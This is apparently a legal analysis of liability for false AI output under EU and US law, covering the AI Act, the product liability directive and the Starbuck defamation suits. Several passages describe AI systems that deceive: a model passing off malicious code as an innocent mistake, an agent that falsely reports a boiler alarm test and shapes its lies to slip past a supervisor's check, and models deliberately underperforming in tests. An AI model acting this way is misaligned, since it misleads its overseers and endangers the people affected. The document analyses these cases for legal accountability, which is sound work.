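The Commission's guidelines mostly leave hallucinations outside Article 5(1)(a). A generative system that "incidentally" presents false information may not be using deceptive techniques, particularly if its provider has informed users about its limitations and added safeguards. The system should also not be intended for, or used in, sensitive areas such as health, education or elections, where serious harm is likely. The recruiter's summary of Doe's judgment probably falls within this exception, although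 hiring is arguably a sensitive area too.

These conditions make sense as rules of care but don't belong in a definition of deception. If a chatbot confuses a witness with a defendant, its provider's failure to include the disclaimer doesn't make that error deceptive.

It is also hard to distinguish an incidental falsehood from a learned technique. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, the model made claims about a product without having any information about it. These claims were not strategic deception, but they might still be a deceptive technique under the Commission's definition, because they present false information in a way that influences buyers and the model learned to make them through training.

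A regulator could investigate by removing the incentive and checking whether the false claims continue, as an expert might do with Doe's negotiation. The regulator would often have better access than Doe's expert, because the Digital Omnibus lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, order companies within its remit to provide access to their systems and explain them.

*Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice could read "purposefully" more strictly. If a court required human intent, Article 5(1)(a) would exclude most strategic deception and cover mainly operator-directed deception.

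### Duties for the most capable models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whatever products companies later build with them. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must test these models, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The rules on models became enforceable only on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

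The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

The safety chapter separates error from deception more clearly than Article 5 does. It lists tendencies that can create systemic risk, with separate entries for hallucinating or producing misinformation and for using capabilities harmfully, for example to manipulate or deceive. Signatories must also try to prevent a model from deliberately performing badly in tests or otherwise deceiving its testers.

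Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the Code lists deception as one possible cause. Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Doe's partner is neither, so one lie about a supply contract would matter under the Code mainly as a sign of a wider tendency to deceive.

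The Code sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health or property or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. Mythos 5's fake accounts would probably not have qualified as a serious incident, since AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Excluding such cases seems a weakness, because an attempt that a maintainer happened to stop can be as informative about a model as one that succeeded.

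By contrast, the part about fundamental rights could be read very broadly, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. Regulators are unlikely to want every false accusation that breaches the GDPR's accuracy principle to count as a serious incident. Under that reading, a chatbot that gives a billion answers a day and wrongly accuses someone in one of every ten million would generate 100 reports daily.

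### Complaints and fines, but no compensation

Anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the body that enforces it. Which authority Doe should complain to may depend on who built the system. The AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large platforms and search engines, such as Grok on X. National authorities supervise most others, including a negotiating service that runs on another company's model. The AI Office must tell a national authority within four months whether it will act on a request, but the Digital Omnibus sets no such deadline for a complaint from Doe.

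A breach of Article 5 can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €140 million. Breaches of Article 50 carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%. The AI Office's fines go into the EU budget, not to Doe.

An investigation could still uncover evidence Doe needs. The AI Office can inspect a company's premises, copy its records and order it to preserve data, perhaps including the logs that show whether the agent opened the background check. But the Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so Doe probably couldn't obtain the file for her own lawsuit. The Office must publish the main content of its decision, which she could cite. If the company instead offers commitments to comply, the Office can make them binding and close the case without finding a breach, which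 would leave Doe with much less to cite.

Someone seeking compensation has to rely on laws other than the AI Act. The Commission states that the Act's prohibitions do not affect liability under EU and national law, and the Digital Omnibus preserves national remedies for victims of "nudification". The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, so the main EU-wide laws for claiming damages are the GDPR and the new Product Liability Directive.

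National law may also allow people to claim damages for a breach of the Act. In Germany, Section 823 of the Civil Code lets people sue over the breach of a statute meant to protect them. Doe could argue that Article 5(1)(a) is such a statute, because it expressly covers harm to people other than the one deceived. The argument would be weaker for the marking duty in Article 50(2), which serves the public's general interest in knowing what AI has produced.

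## Does product liability fit all three?

In a product liability case, the claimant has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused her harm, but not that anyone meant to mislead her. This makes product liability attractive for claims about false AI output. A judge would not need to decide what a model represented as true or whose knowledge counts as the company's, because the same test would apply whether the model made a mistake, made something up at a user's request or lied to reach a goal. But product liability developed through cases about physical dangers such as exploding bottles and faulty brakes, and it protects people from injury and property damage far better than from harm to their reputations.

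### The new European rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces one from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction in May 2026 moved one day earlier. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. However, the directive treats a substantially modified product as new, even if the modification came from a software update or an AI system's continuous learning, so many existing chatbots will probably move to the new rules before long.

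The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. The manufacturer is whoever develops the product or sells it under their own name. The operator of the negotiating service that lied about Jane Doe would therefore be a manufacturer, and the developer of the underlying model would be the manufacturer of a component. Both can be liable for the whole loss. The developer avoids liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product. This defence fits operator-directed deception, where the operator wrote the lie into the agent's instructions.

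A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts apply the expectations of the public, not the victim's own. They must consider the product's foreseeable uses and how its ability to learn affects its safety. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes, so a developer can't defend itself by showing that nobody expected its model's behaviour.

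Disclaimers would also matter less than they did in *Walters*. The recitals state that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and the directive bars companies from using contracts to limit their liability to the injured person.

### Which losses count

Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property that the owner doesn't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that nobody uses professionally. Privacy infringements and *pure economic loss*, meaning lost money without injury to a person or thing, do not trigger liability by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for the money the agent loses.

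| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Doe's damaged reputation | No |
| Wages she loses because an employer believes the accusation | No |
| The $50,000 her firm loses in the negotiation | No |
| Depression that a doctor diagnoses after the accusation spreads | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| Wages she loses because the depression keeps her from working | Yes, if a defect caused the depression |
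| Family photographs that an agent deletes | Yes, unless she can restore them at no cost |

Most defamation therefore falls outside the directive. Mark Walters, James Keene and the Munich publishers would recover nothing under it for the losses they described. The rules on psychological injury create a narrow but strange exception. Doe can recover wages she loses because a false accusation makes her ill, but not wages she loses because her employer dismisses her over it, so claimants will have a strong reason to obtain a diagnosis.

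### Is a chatbot's answer a product?

Even someone with a physical injury may face the objection that a chatbot supplied only words. The directive's recitals state that information is not a product and that product liability should not apply to the content of e-books and other digital files.

The leading European case is *Krone-Verlag*, which the Court of Justice decided under the 1985 directive. On 31 December 2016 an Austrian newspaper published a column recommending grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. It advised leaving the horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the correct time was two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction.

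In *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The court classed the advice as a service and the newspaper as merely its medium, since the mistake concerned the use of horseradish rather than the use of the newspaper itself. The reader could still sue on other grounds, such as fault. *Product Liability for Information products?*, a note in the *European Review of Private Law*, supports the result but not all of the arguments for it.

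Suppose the column had given the right time, but a chatbot on the newspaper's website changed "minutes" to "hours" when a reader asked for a summary. The chatbot's developer would argue that the case is essentially the same, because the reader was again hurt by following bad advice about horseradish. The reader would answer that a person made the mistake in *Krone-Verlag* and the paper and ink were not at fault, whereas here the software made the mistake. The new directive describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". It also covers software supplied as a service, which weakens the court's distinction between products and services. It treats the traffic data that a navigation system receives as a component of that system, so wrong information can make at least some products defective.

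The reader has the better argument when the software itself introduces the error. If the chatbot had accurately summarised a column that was already wrong, her case would look much more like *Krone-Verlag*. A report that a user ordered is closer still to an e-book, because the false content came from a person. But the directive doesn't explicitly make this distinction, and the Court of Justice has not yet decided how the recital applies to generated text.

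### Help with proof

The directive's evidence rules would help a claimant with many of the difficulties that Doe's lawyers face. Once she has made her case plausible, a court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can restrict access to trade secrets, but the company cannot withhold evidence solely because it contains them.

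If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The same presumption applies after an obvious malfunction, such as a glass bottle exploding in normal use. It also applies if the product violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Under the recitals, this includes products that lack the logging required by law, so a company can't benefit from failing to keep those logs.

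A further rule applies to complex technology. If the claimant would still face excessive difficulties proving her case after disclosure, she need only show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of her injury. She does not have to explain how the AI works or why that makes the case hard to prove. The company can rebut each of these presumptions.

A directive generally doesn't let one private party sue another until a country has adopted it into national law, so when claimants can use these rules depends on national legislation. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports on the progress of the 27 member states less than four months before the 9 December deadline. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished adopting the directive, twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly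 known progress.

Germany has since passed its law, which takes effect on 9 December. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) describes it as the first comprehensive revision of German product liability since 1989. Austria's justice ministry had consulted on a draft, but no government bill had reached parliament as of 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret the old national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

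National laws may also differ. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", although the directive generally forbids countries from adopting rules more favourable to claimants than its own.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

People whose claims fall outside the product rules still have to prove fault in most cases. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to cover these claims in 2022.

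The proposal would have made it easier to sue for fault, mainly by presuming causation. If Doe had proved that an operator carelessly ignored her complaint, that this probably influenced the chatbot's next answer, and that she lost a job because of that answer, the court would have presumed that the carelessness caused the false answer. She wouldn't have had to trace the connection through the model. She would still have had to prove the carelessness, unless the operator refused to disclose evidence. The proposal covered any damage that national law compensates, so it could have helped with defamation, where the product rules mostly can't help.

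The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission also saw no prospect of agreement on the text. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay.

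Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. That is a reasonable argument against more duties for companies, but it leaves compensation unresolved, because fines under the Act go to public budgets.

### American design-defect law

American courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the *consumer expectations* test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test works well for a chair that collapses but less well for a chatbot, because consumers disagree about how far to trust a chatbot, and a developer can argue that its disclaimers lowered their expectations.

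Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The jury must weigh the alternative's cost against the harm it would have prevented. That is close to deciding whether the developer took reasonable care, so product liability removes the question of intent more completely than the question of fault.

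Doe would still have to satisfy defamation law under either test. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault, at least on matters of public concern. A judge is unlikely to let her avoid that rule by calling the false sentence a product defect. American product liability also generally excludes purely financial losses, so her firm's claim over the negotiation would fail.

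Physical injuries raise the older question of whether ideas can be products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on a mushroom encyclopedia and ate poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the ideas and expression in the book, partly because the threat of liability without fault could discourage authors. But it distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. It suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product too.

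A chatbot can resemble the book or the chart, depending on what people use it for. Someone who discusses philosophy with it is exchanging ideas, while someone who asks for the safe dose of a drug is using it as an instrument. The developer's marketing should influence which comparison a court prefers.

The best-known ruling on chatbots as products came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024, following months of conversations with characters on the chatbot service Character.AI. On 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The order applied product liability only to defects in the app, not to the ideas or expressions within it. Missing age checks would be a defect in the app, while a character's words look more like expression. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from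 Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) describes the ruling more broadly, saying that the judge treated the company's language model as a product.

The judge also allowed claims against Google as a component maker, because it had supplied technical infrastructure. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. The ruling is an interim decision by one trial court, and it gives little support to a claim that a particular false sentence is a defect.

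A newer lawsuit concerns false information more directly. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often together with spiritual guidance. He says this caused him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Product liability covers this kind of injury, but OpenAI could cite *Winter* to argue that the advice is an idea, not a product. His case would be stronger if he could show a flaw in how ChatGPT handles dangerous symptoms generally, because a court could then evaluate ChatGPT's design instead of the specific advice it gave him.

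The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would remove doubt about whether AI systems are products. It would create a federal product liability claim against developers on grounds including defective design and inadequate warnings. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Even if a later version covered damage to reputation, *Gertz* would still limit defamation liability without fault.

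Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push by some senators to make both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for the models' misuse.

### Is an unavoidable error rate a defect?

Developers can argue that every language model makes mistakes, so nobody is entitled to expect one that doesn't. They could compare their models to medicines with unavoidable side effects. American law has long treated such medicines as acceptable if the maker prepares them properly and warns about the risks. Claimants prefer to compare the models to exploding bottles, which are defective even if the factory took every precaution and only one bottle in a million explodes.

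The bottle comparison is imperfect because an exploding bottle differs from the manufacturer's design, whereas a model that hallucinates is usually running as built. The claimant therefore has to challenge the design. The medicine comparison assumes that nobody could make the product safer, but Kalai and colleagues showed that developers decide how readily a model responds "I don't know". Even if a useful chatbot has to make some errors, it may be possible to reduce its current error rate.

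Suppose 10,000 users a year describe symptoms that could indicate a blood clot in the lung. Of these, 500 have a clot, and the chatbot wrongly reassures 2% of them, or ten people. An alternative design tells everyone with these symptoms to seek medical care. It prevents the ten wrong reassurances but sends up to 9,500 people to a doctor unnecessarily. At $300 a visit, the cost per wrong reassurance prevented is at most:

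9,500 × $300 / 10 = $285,000

A clot in the lung can kill, so a jury could easily find that the alternative was worth the extra refusals. The same error rate on questions about old films would not justify a chatbot that kept refusing to answer. That error rate also wouldn't be a defect under the European directive, which concerns safety, not how well a product does its job. Courts should therefore judge a model's error rate separately for each use.

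### When does misuse excuse the manufacturer?

Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. One recital gives the example of someone who exploits a security weakness. If a chatbot is defective because it lacks a safeguard, its developer cannot escape liability by blaming the user who exploited the gap. The dispute is therefore about whether the product was defective.

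The directive is less clear on whether developers must anticipate forgers. Its examples of foreseeable misuse are mild, such as a machine operator losing concentration or the foreseeable behaviour of children. A recital about obvious malfunctions refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which a developer could cite to argue that it need not anticipate forgers. The example of the security weakness supports the opposite view, because it shows that manufacturers have to anticipate at least some criminals.

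The AI Act's ban on "nudification" systems may settle the question of defect for one type of fabrication. A victim who suffers a diagnosed psychological injury could argue that the court should presume a defect if the provider lacks the safeguards that the ban requires. Doe cannot cite a comparable safety rule about fake news reports.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied non-commercially. But a company that builds a nudification app on an exempt model is liable for defects in the model as well as in its own code.

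American developers can cite gun cases, in which courts have mostly rejected design-defect claims when the gun worked as intended and a criminal fired it. The comparison is limited because a gun can't detect what its owner is aiming at, while a chatbot processes the request before it answers. A chatbot is closer to O'Keefe and colleagues' imaginary self-retracting knife. A safeguard that costs little and refuses few lawful requests is a plausible alternative design for a chatbot, even if there is no equivalent for a gun.

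Safeguards need not be perfect, so a product may not be defective if a user needs great skill and persistence to defeat its reasonable protections. If a user coaxes a chatbot into giving him dangerous dosing advice and then follows it, a court applying the directive can reduce or refuse his compensation because of his own fault.

### Is a rare tendency to deceive a defect?

The lie in Doe's negotiation caused only financial loss, so the directive does not cover it. But suppose an agent managing an apartment building's maintenance falsely reports that it tested a gas boiler's alarm, because its training rewarded completed tasks. The alarm later fails and a tenant suffers carbon monoxide poisoning. She could claim compensation for her injury without proving that the agent intended to deceive.

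A developer's argument that its agent almost always reports honestly carries limited weight in European law where lives are at stake. In a 2015 case about pacemakers made by Boston Scientific, the Court of Justice held that a device can count as defective if it belongs to a series with a potential defect, even if nobody has shown that the particular device has that defect. The new directive preserves this approach for products from the same series as one already proven defective. Copies of the same model are more alike than any two pacemakers, although the instructions and tools that operators add can change how they behave.

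Frequency is also a poor guide to the danger of deception. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the agent's reports is false by mistake, and a supervisor's check catches 90% of these. One false report in 10,000 gets through. Another agent lies in only 1 in 5,000 reports, but it writes them to pass the check, which catches just 10%. The share that gets through is then:

1/5,000 × 0.9 = 1.8 in 10,000

The second agent produces a fifth as many false reports but almost twice as many that nobody catches. So although the tenant doesn't need to prove deception to win, evidence of it could help her show that the agent was unsafe. She could also propose a different remedy, such as a sensor that confirms the alarm test without relying on the agent's report.

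A developer can raise the *development risk* defence, which applies if the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. The defence is very unlikely to succeed for hallucination, which researchers have documented for years. It is more plausible for deception that appears only in unusual conditions, though it would be harder to use for Mythos 5, whose behaviour AISI could reproduce in simulations. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude this defence.

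Comparisons between models would be useful but inconclusive. An American claimant could cite Opus 4.8, which attacked far less often than Mythos 5 in AISI's simulations, as evidence that a safer design existed. Anthropic could answer that a less capable model is a different product, not a safer version of the same one. Later, improved models would help the claimant less, because under the directive a better product doesn't by itself make an earlier one defective, and American federal courts generally don't admit later safety improvements as proof of a defect.

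The directive also leaves a gap before release. A manufacturer is not liable for a product it has neither placed on the market nor put into service, so someone an AI agent injures during a developer's internal tests would probably need another legal basis for a claim. The host of *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) says recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate over responsibility for harm during testing. Van Sparrentak wants a new liability act to cover AI testing and development.

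## What goes wrong when the three are confused?

Between them, the two sides in *Starbuck v. Google* describe the same false statements as a model's mistakes, a user's inventions and a company's deliberate lies. Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google in Delaware on 22 October 2025. He alleges that Google built its AI to defame people its executives disagree with. Google replies that all language models hallucinate and that Starbuck provoked its models into doing so.

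How the false statements are classified could decide Starbuck's case against Google. If they were model errors, he has to show that somebody at Google knew they were false or recklessly ignored the risk that they were. If he told the models to make them up, he has hardly any claim. If Google designed its models to produce them, which would be operator-directed deception, he could ask for punitive damages. Nobody in the case alleges strategic deception, because on Starbuck's theory Google chose both the goal and the lies.

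### The statements and the "confession"

The complaint in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025) lists 22 statements that Google's AI products, mainly the models Gemma and Gemini, allegedly produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include claims that at least eight women had accused Starbuck of sexual misconduct, that he took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 and that he had shot a man in a Nashville car park. The models cited nonexistent articles, some under the names of real journalists, and named nonexistent accusers. Google has not argued that any of the statements is true.

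Starbuck had complained long before he sued. In December 2023 Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, falsely connected him with the white supremacist Richard Spencer. He posted about it on X, tagging Google's chief executive, and corresponded with a Google employee who tried to help. His lawyers wrote to the company on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

When Starbuck sued, a Google spokesperson attributed most of the allegations to Bard hallucinations that the company had addressed in 2023, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. That can't explain the 22 statements, which all date from 2025. The spokesperson added that "if you're creative enough, you can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading". By 17 November Google had made this a legal argument, accusing Starbuck in a motion to dismiss of purposely misusing its AI tools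 to make them "hallucinate", according to Brittain (2025) in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*. That wording conflates model error with user-directed fabrication. Starbuck's lawyer called the accusation "victim blaming".

Starbuck's evidence of a plot comes mostly from Gemini. On 9 September 2025, in response to a prompt, it generated text stating that its falsehoods about him were not simply a "hallucination" but "a deliberate, engineered bias". It also put the number of users who had received them at 2,843,917. Later it generated text stating that Google's motive was to silence a critic of its censorship policies.

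Eugene Volokh, writing for Reason, calls such admissions "red herrings" and doesn't think they are even evidence of what happened. Shkolnikov's experiments support this view, since the models generated explanations for decisions they had never made. The complaint also supports it. In 2023 Bard wrote that Google had apologised to Starbuck, which he says never happened. In August 2025 Gemma retracted its claim about sexual abuse but wrote in the same answer that the invented women had actually accused him of emotional abuse.

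Google objected that Starbuck calls its AI a habitual liar and yet believes its confession. These positions can be consistent, because liars sometimes tell the truth. The law of evidence gives some weight to damaging admissions, on the theory that people seldom invent facts that hurt them. But Gemini had no money or reputation to lose, and the user's question may have suggested the answer. The exact number of users Gemini gave would support the confession only if Gemini could look up what it had told other people, and Starbuck points to nothing that suggests it could.

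One better piece of evidence for political bias in the complaint is that Bard argued for executing Starbuck but refused to argue for executing the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Comparing similar requests about different people is a sensible test, but a single pair proves little, especially as she is far more famous and Google may have taken extra care over prominent politicians. An expert could repeat the comparison with 50 activists from each side who are about as well known as Starbuck. The expert should also test for invented crimes, since writing a nasty argument on request is a different fault. According to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, Google cited an independent study that found it had "the least biased LLM" among its competitors. A good average result makes a general political bias less likely, but it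 can't rule out a bias against Starbuck in particular.

### What the Delaware judge decided

Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July 2026. Under Delaware's standard, a claim survives this stage if it is reasonably conceivable that the claimant could win, which she treated as a test of possibility rather than probability. Federal courts set a higher bar by requiring the claim to be plausible. The Hoover Institution describes Delaware's rules as "unusually permissive", so this ruling is weaker evidence of the strength of Starbuck's case than Judge Durkin's interim ruling is of Keene's.

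The low standard explains how Adams treated Gemini's figure of 2,843,917 users. Google argued that Starbuck had not identified who received the 22 statements. Adams answered that Google's AI might track its users, might have counted them correctly and might have given the figure without manipulation. If so, she could infer that some of those users had seen the statements. She also relied on two people who had approached Starbuck. One was a woman whose mothers' group had looked at a "biography" from Google's AI that mentioned assault allegations, and the other was a stranger who had read there that Starbuck joined the riot. These two are much better evidence of publication than Gemini's figure, but Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that they would eventually have to give their names and testify.

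Google also relied on *Walters v. OpenAI*, which the claimant lost on three independent grounds (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Adams did not follow it because the Georgia judge had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas she had no evidence before her. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement. And Starbuck alleges deliberate design and repeated warnings, while Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the particular output would probably be false.

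The harder question was actual malice, which Starbuck must prove because both sides accept, for now, that he is a public figure. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 case that introduced actual malice, when the defendant is an organisation, malice must be "brought home" to the people responsible for the publication. The newspaper had printed an advertisement containing errors that articles in its files contradicted. The Supreme Court held that having those articles on file did not show that the people responsible for the advertisement knew it was false.

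This rule makes Gemini's confession less useful to Starbuck. Even if accurate, it would only point him towards the engineers or executives who ordered the bias, and he would still have to prove what they knew. The rule would also weaken Jane Doe's case if a court treated her as a public figure. The background check in the negotiating agent's files is like the articles in the newspaper's files, except that the agent may have read it.

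Google pointed out that Starbuck's letters had gone to its legal department, not its engineers. Adams found no binding case that required Starbuck to notify the responsible people directly. She reasoned that managing these systems is a team effort and that the lawyers might be among those responsible for policing the output. She also noted that little case law applies the rule to AI.

Adams also refused to rule out that Google's AI could examine its own programming, that it knew Google had engineered it to defame people like Starbuck, and that it reported this accurately. She called the theory "sensational", a word Calvert (2026) also highlights in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, but left it for discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence. Adams was right not to weigh evidence before then, but Delaware judges may reject unreasonable inferences. This one comes close to being unreasonable,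 because training shapes a model's behaviour without giving the model a record of why its developers chose that training.

She didn't need the confession, because the argument that Google had notice is stronger and doesn't rely on anything Gemini generated. Google received both letters before the first of the 22 statements appeared. Adams thought the letters might have described the same accusations, and that the responsible people might have read them and done nothing. Volokh likewise thinks that continuing to publish the falsehoods after Google's executives and lawyers knew of them might establish actual malice.

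But neither side gave Adams the letters, so she did not know which falsehoods they mentioned. Five of the 22 statements appeared on 14 August, two days after the second letter, and Google could argue that nobody can repair a model that fast. The claim about the shooting appeared more than two months later, but the letters would be relevant to it only if Google's AI had already produced something similar by August. Adams was also willing to consider the older complaints about Bard, because Google later combined Bard with Gemini and the two might share a defect.

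The judge did not rule on the merits. Google conceded that an AI's output can be defamatory, but only for the purposes of its motion, and she took no position on that question. No further ruling has appeared in news coverage since July.

### Model errors blamed on users or on plots

In Starbuck's earlier case against Meta, the company treated a model error as a user's content. In August 2024 Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, stated that Starbuck had been at the Capitol riot. According to his complaint in *Starbuck v. Meta* (2025), he was at home in Tennessee that day. His lawyer wrote to Meta on 5 August. Four days later a Facebook support address replied that Meta did not understand how it "may be responsible for this content" and suggested contacting whoever had posted it.

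Users had posted screenshots, but Meta's own model had written the accusation. The reply was probably not Meta's considered position, because it reads like a standard letter about users' posts and Meta's outside lawyer was promising an investigation at the same time. A person without a lawyer might have received only that letter. She would then have looked for a human author who didn't exist, while Meta, the only company that could fix the model, considered the complaint closed.

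Google's argument that Starbuck provoked the statements could also hide a defect in the model. Mind Matters' *Does It Matter WHY a Chatbot Slanders You?* (2025) quotes the motion in which Google asked "who was at the keyboard" and whether the user was "genuinely looking for information or simply engaging in adversarial testing". These are fair questions about publication, but answering them wouldn't show that the model works properly, and someone who checks whether a chatbot is still defaming him has not asked it to make anything up.

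Suppose a chatbot accuses a man of assault in 60 of 100 conversations that contain leading questions, but in only 3 of 100 where the user simply asks who he is. Most of the screenshots in his lawsuit may then come from leading questions. But if 10,000 people a year ask the simple question, about 300 of them will read the accusation without provoking it. A court that dismissed his case because "the user made it do it" would leave that defect in place and encourage developers to respond to complaints by investigating the people who make them.

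An error can also be mistaken for deliberate deception. If Google's account is right, Starbuck's whole theory is an example. A less obvious one is in Adams's opinion, where she noted that courts accept fabrication as evidence of actual malice and that Google's AI allegedly fabricates its sources. Inferring malice from fabrication is sound for a reporter, who knows when he has made up an article, but a language model can produce a convincing citation merely because it has learned what citations look like. A jury that judged the *Rolling Stone* article Gemini invented as it would judge one invented by a reporter could find malice in an ordinary hallucination.

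The developer might then pay punitive damages for a plan that nobody had. It would also have a reason to train its models never to admit mistakes, because claimants would quote the admissions in court. That training would deprive users of corrections like Gemma's retraction, which, despite its faults, told the reader that the accusation of sexual abuse was false.

The Meta settlement shows how confusion about the cause can affect the remedy. Meta and Robby Starbuck settled in August 2025, and he became a consultant to the company. Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim* quotes a joint statement in which they promised to work on both political bias and hallucinations. Attitude's *Meta anti-LGBTQ right-wing Robby Starbuck to advise on preventing AI political bias* reports that he had sought $5 million and that Meta did not disclose whether it paid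 him anything.

Bias and hallucination need different repairs. A model that makes up crimes about obscure people of every political persuasion should say "I don't know" more often, but one that does this mainly to conservatives has some other fault, perhaps in its training data. It is unclear from the joint statement which of these Meta found. If it was the first, a consultant on political fairness would do little to prevent more false accusations.

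### Fabrications blamed on the machine

Someone who tells an AI to write a falsehood can easily claim afterward that the AI made a mistake. For example, Doe's former colleague could post the fake news report and then claim that he asked an innocent question and believed the answer. If a court accepts this without seeing the full chat log, it will find him careless at most, and Doe's best remaining defendant will be the company whose chatbot followed the colleague's instructions.

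Google in effect accuses Starbuck of deliberately obtaining the statements and then suing over them as Google's own. No court has tested that accusation, and even if true, it wouldn't explain what the mothers' group allegedly read. If developers regularly had to pay damages for their users' lies, they would make their models refuse more harmless requests about real people.

Another mistake is to treat a user's instruction as the model's own scheme. The Consumer Federation of America warned against this in the case of Grok's images. Describing the model as an "AI gone rogue" excuses the people involved and encourages legislators to write rules for runaway machines, when a stricter filter might have prevented most of the harm.

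### Deception excused as a mistake or as an order

Strategic deception is most likely to be mistaken for error, because everyone involved has a reason to prefer that explanation. Claude Mythos 5, for example, passed its malicious code off as an innocent mistake. Someone who believed that might have asked for a corrected version and never investigated the fake accounts recommending the code.

*Can AI Defame?*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, sets out the defence that hallucinations do not result from human choice and therefore can't meet the requirement of actual malice. The same argument would cover strategic deception, since no person chose those lies either. A company that expects to win in both cases has little reason to find out whether its model made an error or deceived strategically, and an investigation might turn up evidence that a claimant could use.

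Disclaimers raise a related problem, because people who read that a system "may include mistakes" will probably assume that the mistakes are more or less random. Suppose that 2% of the negotiating agent's statements to Doe's partner are false. If these are random slips, some will favour the operator, others will favour Doe's firm, and many will concern nothing important. If the agent lies only when the price depends on it, almost all the false statements will cost the firm money. The partner would need to be far more suspicious in the second case, but the warning would be the same.

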